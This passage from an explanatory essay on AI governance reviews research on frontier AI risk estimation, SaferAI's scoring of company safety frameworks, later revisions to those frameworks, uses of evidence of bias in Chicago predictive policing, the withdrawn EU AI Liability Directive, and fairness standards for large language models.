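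Those suggestions help only in part. Monitoring provides information after people have begun using the model, but a company must decide whether to release it before then. Scenarios can stand in for a context, since a company can estimate the risk of ransomware attacks on small businesses without listing everything else the model might do. But the estimate then covers only that scenario, and a company that works from a preset list may never write the scenario that matters.

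The other objection is that numerical estimates may look more precise than they are. In the invented weapons example, changing one guess from 100 groups to ten changed the answer tenfold, and nobody knows the right figure. The open-problems paper also warns that scores can hide uncertainty, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk, and that harms such as discrimination are hard to estimate even in words. If companies gave priority to the risks they could quantify, discrimination could again get too little attention.

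Still, a company that relies on a capability threshold has to make similar guesses but can leave them unwritten. An estimate with a range and stated assumptions at least lets an outsider dispute the number of groups. The objection is therefore much stronger against a single figure than against estimation in general. Neither paper calls for an aviation-style number, and the memo asks companies only to explain why they chose to express risk in words or figures.

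Adopting ISO 31000 would not provide the missing limit either, because the standard lets each organisation set its own criteria. Neither paper tests whether companies that follow such standards more closely cause less harm. The case for the standards rests on their record in other industries and on the argument that outsiders can't check a judgement without seeing the reasoning behind it.

### SaferAI's scores

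*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the organisation SaferAI, covers more companies. It scores the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit against 65 weighted criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The criteria are deliberately ambitious and the field is young, so low scores are unsurprising.

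A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 75 percent on risk governance but only 28 percent on risk analysis and evaluation. Companies could thus improve their governance a lot by imitating each other, but they have few good examples of how to decide how much risk is acceptable. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not give a probability it would accept. Every company scored 10 percent or less on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified.

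These findings closely match the memo, but the two sources' agreement about what a good framework should contain is partly agreement among the same people. Siméon Campos of SaferAI co-wrote both, and his colleague Henry Papadatos co-wrote the SaferAI study and the open-problems paper. The 65 criteria come from an earlier framework by Campos and others, which both of Ziosi's papers cite.

The scoring also covers seven companies outside the memo's main comparison. Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of the AI company G42, which came third. They judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Different scoring choices can change the ranking. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this study, but a broader assessment by AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent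 and Meta 5 percent.

### Revisions since the memo

Part of the memo was out of date when it appeared, because it used version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 3.0 had come out on 22 September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) said the new risk assessment process included systematic risk identification and explicit decisions on whether risks were acceptable, which were two of the memo's recommendations. In April 2026, version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) added "tracked capability levels" for some risks.

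Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after SaferAI had scored the old one. It now publishes Risk Reports, which cover capabilities, possible routes to harm and safeguards together and assess overall risk. Anthropic (2026) says they quantify risk across all its deployed models. This is much closer to what the memo recommended. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. METR's review shows how outside scrutiny can partly correct for that.

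In the same rewrite, Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The open-problems paper describes a related danger, in which each company measures its risk against its rivals' models and total risk rises without anyone noticing.

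OpenAI still bases its approach on the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which the memo examined. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the EU Code and Californian law. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

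Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A standard reviewed every five years could not keep up with such frequent changes to thresholds and safeguards. It could more easily set lasting requirements, such as having companies explain how their test results relate to likelihood and severity.

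## Who decides what counts as evidence of harm, and who should write the standards?

Ziosi's research on algorithmic bias raises another difficulty for risk assessment. People can accept the same result and still want opposite things done about it.

### One finding of bias, six uses

In 2022, researchers at the University of Chicago published an algorithm that uses public crime records to forecast where and when crime will occur in the city. They also used it to examine the police, and found that when crime rose in wealthier neighbourhoods, arrests rose too, but in poorer neighbourhoods arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. The developers called this "enforcement bias". They thought overstretched police were prioritising wealthier areas and recommended allocating patrols according to need. In *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) asked what different people would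 do with such evidence. No police force was using the tool at the time.

Ziosi interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area. Seven came from community organisations, including four from groups that help people returning from prison. Six were researchers, one of whom had helped develop the tool, and five worked in or with the public sector, including two police officers. The authors looked for recurring themes in the transcripts and compared them with policy documents. They found six ways of using evidence of bias.

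| Use | Example from the interviews |
| --- | --- |
| Reform policing | A senior researcher wanted better allocation of patrols because poor neighbourhoods were both over- and under-policed |
| Reaffirm current policing | A police officer denied any bias: officers go where "the data says that's where we need to be" |
| Reject the tool | The leader of a re-entry organisation said that such a system could not be neutral and that nobody should use it |
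| Reveal police conduct | A research group used freedom of information requests to publish data on police misconduct |
| Reframe crime | Community workers traced crime to segregation and a lack of investment in Black and Brown areas |
| Repair communities | An organiser asked how the information could help build healthy communities |

People's views did not simply follow from their jobs. One police officer wanted to try the tool, while the other worried that this kind of technology would keep officers behind their desks. The developer did not want police to use the tool directly to allocate patrols. The senior researcher thought nobody needed an algorithm to conclude that patrols were in the wrong places.

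The interviewees may not all have been responding to the same evidence. Only eight had direct experience or knowledge of the algorithm, and several had not heard of it before. The developers had measured a difference between rich and poor areas, but many interviewees talked about race. Some were probably expressing a general view of policing rather than interpreting the arrest figures. The study is therefore good evidence that finding bias doesn't determine the remedy, but it can't show how common each view is. The researchers approached 62 people, found many of them through referrals, and could not pay participants. One participant declined to suggest others because academics so often exploited the community.

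Ziosi and Pruss argue that people who have been through the criminal justice system are better placed to see its injustices than officials or academics, so responses to bias should start from their experience. They oppose developing tools like this one in any form. Ziosi had described a similar aim on the Oxford Internet Institute's project page, *leveraging algorithmic bias as evidence to support marginalized communities*, where she focused on how the evidence could help communities expose disparities and challenge such tools.

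This position is defensible, but the interviews alone can't establish it, partly because affected communities disagree among themselves. One police officer said a "silent majority" in Black and Brown neighbourhoods wanted officers there. A community worker acknowledged that many older Black residents ask for more police, but thought they did so because they knew of no other option. The authors interviewed organisations rather than a cross-section of residents, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

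### Evidence the victim cannot see

The people Ziosi interviewed in Chicago had a published finding to discuss, but someone harmed by an AI system may have nothing comparable to show a court. The AI Act aims to prevent harm and does not compensate victims. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was a proposal to make it easier for victims to sue under national laws, which usually require them to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the damage.

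Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant a loan because an AI system gave him a low credit score. He suspects racial bias but can't see how the system works. The proposal would have given him two legal tools.

The first was court-ordered disclosure. If the system's provider refused to give him relevant evidence, he could ask a court to order it to do so. This applied only to systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for credit scoring. He would need enough facts to make his claim plausible, for instance that white applicants with similar finances had received loans. The court would limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and would protect trade secrets. If he was suing the provider and it disobeyed the order, the court would presume the provider had breached its duty of care unless the provider could show otherwise.

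The second was a rebuttable presumption of a causal link. Suppose the documents showed that the provider had ignored the AI Act's requirements on the quality of training data. The applicant could now prove fault, but not that the poor data had lowered his score. The court would presume that link if it was likely in the circumstances. The provider could rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that a properly trained system gave the applicant the same score. The applicant would still have to prove that the score led to the refusal and that he had suffered damage.

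In *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)*, Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023) thought these devices would help with the "liability gap", the difficulty of establishing who is responsible, but would leave an "information gap". Victims may not know that an AI system was involved or that it treated them worse than others. The loan applicant at least receives a refusal, which may prompt him to ask questions. A woman whom an automated system never shows adverts for better-paid jobs has no reason to suspect harm, so she wouldn't know to ask for disclosure.

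The paper also argued that the proposal shifted the claimant's burden from proving fault to obtaining and understanding evidence. The proposal did not define "plausible", so a company that knew its own system could easily dispute an outsider's account. A claimant who obtained the documents would need technical and legal expertise to understand them. Definitions of fault and causation would still differ between countries, so a victim's chances of success would depend on where they brought the claim.

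They seem to have overstated one hurdle by writing that courts could order a defendant to disclose evidence only after the claimant had made every proportionate attempt to get it from that defendant. According to the Commission's explanation, that condition applied to requests made to companies that were not defendants.

Their most useful recommendation was to encourage providers to share information about high-risk systems with trusted third parties, such as independent auditors, so that groups more exposed to bias or error could be notified. An auditor can compare the adverts shown to thousands of men and women, which no single job-seeker can do. But the authors didn't say what the incentives would be or who would notify these groups. They also recommended rewarding companies for using models that people can interpret, which is much easier for credit scoring than for a large language model.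 The paper is a legal analysis with hypothetical cases, and no court applied the two devices.

### What became of the proposal

Ziosi and colleagues wanted the AI liability directive to do more, but many of the politicians who had to approve it doubted that it was needed. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says US opposition may have played a part but argues that the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May, the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims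 and AI Liability* (2025) also gives the lack of any prospect of agreement as the reason.

The argument resumed in a parliamentary debate in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability law, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments' reluctance and said that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's negotiators, had pointed out that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating anyone. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) covers both arguments.

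The product liability rules fill only part of the gap. They apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summary, and victims don't have to prove fault. When the Commission proposed both directives, EUbusiness explained that they had similar rules on disclosure and presumptions. But the product rules cover harm such as injury, damage to property and loss of data, whereas the withdrawn directive could also have covered discrimination. The loan applicant and the job-seeker will therefore have to rely on other laws.

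### Fairness as a test case for standards

The auditors Ziosi and colleagues had in mind would need agreed ways to test for bias. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) examined whether international standards bodies such as ISO and IEC could provide them. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people at competing institutions, and people in government and companies who apply the standards. They wanted this range because standards-writers have an interest in their own institution doing the work.

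The test case was fairness in large language models. A tester can count how many applicants from each group a hiring algorithm selects, but a language model writes text for many different purposes, its developer updates it often, and any bias can spread to every product built on it. Interviewees generally thought standards could help and respected the established bodies' procedures, but they also described four obstacles.

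First, companies have little incentive to adopt the standards. Railways need a common gauge to run trains on each other's tracks, but a chatbot works whether or not it meets a fairness standard. Regulation or certification could provide an incentive, although a certificate may lose its value when the developer updates the model. Companies also face a confusing number of similar documents from industry groups and government institutes.

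Another obstacle is that fairness involves value judgements, but standards committees are used to settling disputes on technical grounds. Under the US "four-fifths rule", for example, a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's. If an employer hires half of its male applicants, a rate below 40 percent for women is a warning sign. One interviewee said a standard based on this rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK.

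Participation is also unequal. The ISO/IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries, but members from the Global South often abstain, and small companies and civil society groups struggle to find the time and money. One interviewee said Big Tech pays experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts can barely manage five. Each country has one vote, so some large companies gain influence over several votes by placing people on several national committees. OpenAI, by contrast, was largely absent.

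An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Some interviewees said wider participation had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. Efforts to make participation more equal can therefore make the delays worse.

### Dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi propose that the established bodies write general standards for well-understood issues, while faster institutions write detailed technical specifications. An ISO standard might require developers to test each new model for bias and record what they did about the results. A specification would set out the test questions, languages and scoring, and its authors could revise it as models changed. Candidates to write the specifications include MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, and government AI safety institutes. MLCommons already has a formal link to the ISO/IEC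 committee, but the institutes' links appeared weak.

The authors reject two alternatives. One is to let newer organisations replace the established bodies, as happened with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded and ISO largely failed. They argue that companies had to agree on internet standards for their networks to connect, but have much less reason to agree on strict rules about harm to others. Governments also already rely on the established bodies, which have certification systems. Companies' weak incentive to agree is a good argument for outside pressure, but that pressure need not come through a standards body. The EU's Code, for example, relies on the AI Act instead.

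The other option is for the established bodies to speed up. ISO has fast-track procedures and already publishes some technical specifications. Roberts and Ziosi argue that rushing would weaken the consensus that gives these bodies their authority, and that the bodies would still be slower than their competitors. The trade-off is plausible, but the paper does not compare how long the newer institutions take or how good their documents are. It also relies on one test case, which Roberts and Ziosi do not present as representative.

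Their proposal has a weakness, because the faster institutions may be closer to industry. The authors say these institutions work more closely with advanced AI companies, and that some companies prefer them to the established bodies. They warn that ISO's fast-track procedures risk "corporate capture" because these procedures involve less scrutiny, but a consortium without formal consensus rules could have the same problem. Their proposed reforms, including grants for academics and participants from the Global South, are for the established bodies.

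In their defence, large companies already have a lot of influence at ISO, and government institutes are at least not industry groups. The risk also depends on the subject. In fairness testing, whoever chooses the questions and the pass mark also decides which groups' treatment matters and how much inequality is acceptable. A consortium of AI companies should not make those choices alone, even if a standards body has approved the general principles.
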